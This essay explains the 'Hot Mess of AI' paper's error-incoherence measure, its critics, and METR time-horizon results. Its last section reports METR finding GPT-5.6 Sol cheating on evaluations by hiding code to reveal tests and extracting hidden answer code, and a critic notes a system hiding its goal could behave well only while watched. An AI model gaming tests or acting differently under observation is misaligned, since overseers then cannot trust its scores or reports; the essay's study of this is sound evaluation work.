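In 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked four people to list 60 machine-learning models, animals and other organisms, famous humans, and institutions. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. He didn't tell them what he expected to find. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, reports that within each category, the entities one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the other. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence.

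The survey measured opinions, and its question about coherence required raters to consider both how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity undermines itself. A reader commenting on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a forum post that criticises the later paper, notes that a thermostat seems more coherent than Google by the first standard. But that may only mean that Google pursues more things. Someone who raises children, runs a shop and plays chess has several aims that need not conflict. The raters also disagreed widely about coherence, though they largely agreed about intelligence.

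### Splitting an error into two parts

Hägele and colleagues replaced the opinions with measurements. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error in two. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from each other:

Error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Over a set of questions, it is

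Error-incoherence = Σ variance ÷ Σ error

It is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and 1 if its answers are right on average and all the error comes from variation between attempts.

Suppose a bridge is 100 metres long, and two models estimate its length. Each model has two answers that it gives equally often.

| | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
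| Older model | 106 or 114 | 100 | 16 | 116 | 14% |
| Newer model | 98 or 104 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 90% |

The newer model's error is less than a tenth of the older model's, and its answers vary less. But its error-incoherence is far higher, because bias fell much faster than variance.

For programming tasks, the researchers gave an agent 1 for each automatic test its code passed and 0 for each it failed. If an agent passes a test with probability *p*, its error on that test is 1 − *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)², and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Its error-incoherence on the test is therefore *p*. An agent that passes a test 90% of the time has an error-incoherence of 90%, and one that never passes has an error-incoherence of 0, because its result never varies.

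### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. They note that these were frontier models in the summer of 2025. These models are now well behind the best ones.

The tasks included difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and safety-related questions, such as whether the model would object to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question, and for the science and general-knowledge questions they also varied the worked examples in the prompt.

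In all these settings, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two available answers on almost every attempt. This is an extreme example, which the researchers chose because it had some of the highest variance in their data.

The effect of size was less clear. The researchers grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, and treated the group with the longest reasoning as the hardest. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. As models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but held steady or rose on the hardest ones, although the rise was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions. Google's Gemma 3 models also became more error-incoherent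 with size on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained tiny models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger ones ended closer to that point, and their bias shrank faster than their variance. The researchers suggest that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. But these models always took the step to which they gave the highest probability, so the variance came from different starting points, which is not quite the same as giving different answers to the same question.

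### Does difficulty explain the result?

Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, and they also get more of those questions wrong. But more mistakes don't automatically raise error-incoherence, because it is a share of the error. When a programming test becomes so hard that an agent never passes it, error-incoherence on that test falls to zero. This is a reason to doubt the view of one reader of the critical post, who thought the main result was obvious because harder tasks produce more mistakes.

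Differences in difficulty between questions can't fully explain the pattern. For each science question, the researchers split a model's attempts at the median length. The longer and shorter halves contained the same questions and were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. The researchers found the same when they split the programming attempts by number of actions.

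However, this control doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. Another critic suggested that short arguments may support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while longer arguments can support more. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model answered it. Confusion on a particular attempt might also make a model reason for longer.

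The researchers also found that error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when they gave the models a larger reasoning budget. So extra reasoning can help when a developer allows for it, even though unusually long attempts at the same question are less consistent. They think larger budgets may let models correct more of their own mistakes.

They also checked whether the models' answers varied only because the models had to pick one when unsure. The pattern remained when the Anthropic and OpenAI models could give a probability for each answer instead. In a separate analysis of Qwen3, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did. This helps to separate the effect of length from that of size, but not from that of difficulty.

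Averaging several attempts reduces the variance without changing the bias. If the newer model in the bridge example averaged nine independent estimates, its variance would fall from 9 to 1, and its error-incoherence from 90% to 50%. But an agent usually can't average repeated attempts at an action such as deleting a file or sending an email.

### Is this really incoherence?

None of these controls addresses the main objection in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, that the measure doesn't match what people normally mean by incoherence. The measure rates a nearly perfect model as highly incoherent if its few errors are random, and a broken model as coherent if it gives the same answer to every question. The post also says the paper's abstract gives too much weight to the few cases in which larger models did worse.

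One of the paper's authors accepted much of this in a reply and suggested calling the measure "cross-sample error-consistency", distinguishing it from how few errors a model makes and from whether the errors within one attempt are related. The current version of the paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence", and the summary describes the relationship between error-incoherence and intelligence as inconsistent.

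The argument about AI concerns conflicting preferences and the losses they cause, and error-incoherence doesn't measure either. A model could choose the same option every time a pairwise choice is repeated and still have a preference cycle. Random choice can also be a good strategy, as in rock paper scissors, where a player who picks each move at random with equal probability is hard to beat because no opponent can predict the next move.

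A reader who defended the paper argued that the measure is still relevant to one danger, that a capable system has a settled goal its developers did not intend. Such a system would be able to pursue that goal effectively, so we would expect it to fail in the same direction repeatedly. Errors that vary between attempts are therefore some evidence against such a goal. The critic replied that a system hiding its goal would behave well while researchers were watching, and its remaining errors could then be random.

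The evidence is also limited because the tasks had clear targets, such as the right answer or a passing test. Hägele and colleagues say that if the training target is badly chosen, consistent pursuit of the wrong thing could become the main source of error as models improve. A consistent error also doesn't have to come from a wrong goal, since a model that always fails a physics question may not know the physics.

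### Tasks that take people a working day

A model can make fewer errors overall even if a larger share of its remaining errors are random. The nonprofit evaluator METR tracks this improvement by the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long skilled humans take. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which METR expects it to succeed four times out of five. Both horizons measure the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

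According to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, GPT-3.5 could do tasks that took a programmer about 30 seconds. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these figures for later models, taken from METR's data file:

| Model and release date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
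| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Early Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

The last row is very uncertain. When METR added that model in May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55.1 hours.

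Even so, models have become more reliable on tasks of a given length. If success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, the figures in the table imply that Opus 4.5 would complete about 77% of one-hour tasks and the early Mythos Preview about 91%.

If an agent had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, its chance of completing a task of length *t* would be 0.5^(*t*/*h*), where *h* is its 50% horizon. This equals 80% when *t* is about 0.32*h*, so the 50% horizon would be about three times the 80% horizon. The measured ratios are all higher, so models fail short tasks more often than a constant chance of failure would predict. A likely reason is that some tasks are hard for a model however short they are.

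METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks half the time, it would succeed on 50% of all attempts, and two-thirds of its failures would be on tasks it never solved. Its error-incoherence would be about 17% if each attempt were scored as a pass or a fail. A model with an even chance on every task would have the same success rate but an error-incoherence of 50%. So a time horizon doesn't show how consistent a model is from one attempt to the next.

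### What steady success requires

Long tasks require some consistency within each attempt. If a single mistake ruined a task of 1,000 steps, an agent would need to get each step right about 99.93% of the time to finish half its attempts. An agent that finishes long tasks must either make very few mistakes or correct the ones it makes. It also has to keep later steps in line with earlier ones, because a model that kept changing what it was building would rarely finish.

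But METR's tasks make recovery easier than much real work does. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Few of the tasks punish mistakes, few require careful use of a limited resource, and none involve another autonomous agent. So a model could do well on all these tasks and still be open to exploitation. It might pay for swaps around a preference cycle, but the tasks wouldn't reveal this because nobody offers it any swaps and it seldom has a budget to waste.

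METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes capabilities as improving fast and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

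OpenAI's own research figures are also mixed. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), says that the company's agents now complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates vary widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle at 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

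### Steady work towards what?

Success on a long task shows that a model can keep working towards a goal, but not that the goal is its own. A model that repairs software for one user and writes a legal brief for the next may pursue whatever goal each prompt sets, in which case it would act consistently within each task but have no common goal across them. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on difficult, long tasks, but says its summary doesn't assess whether the model has particular alignment properties.

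A model may also pursue a goal slightly different from the user's. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats attempts in which the model cheated. According to Metavert, it is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. An agent that cheats may be very good at getting a high score, and we can't tell from a measure of success alone whether it is aiming for the score or trying to solve the problem.

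If a model looks for the hidden tests at every opportunity across repeated attempts, even when the task is reworded, it probably has a stable tendency to pursue the score. If it cheats on only one attempt in ten, its behaviour looks more like an occasional lapse. METR notes that its prompts can also affect how often a model cheats, so researchers would have to vary them before concluding much about the model's goals.
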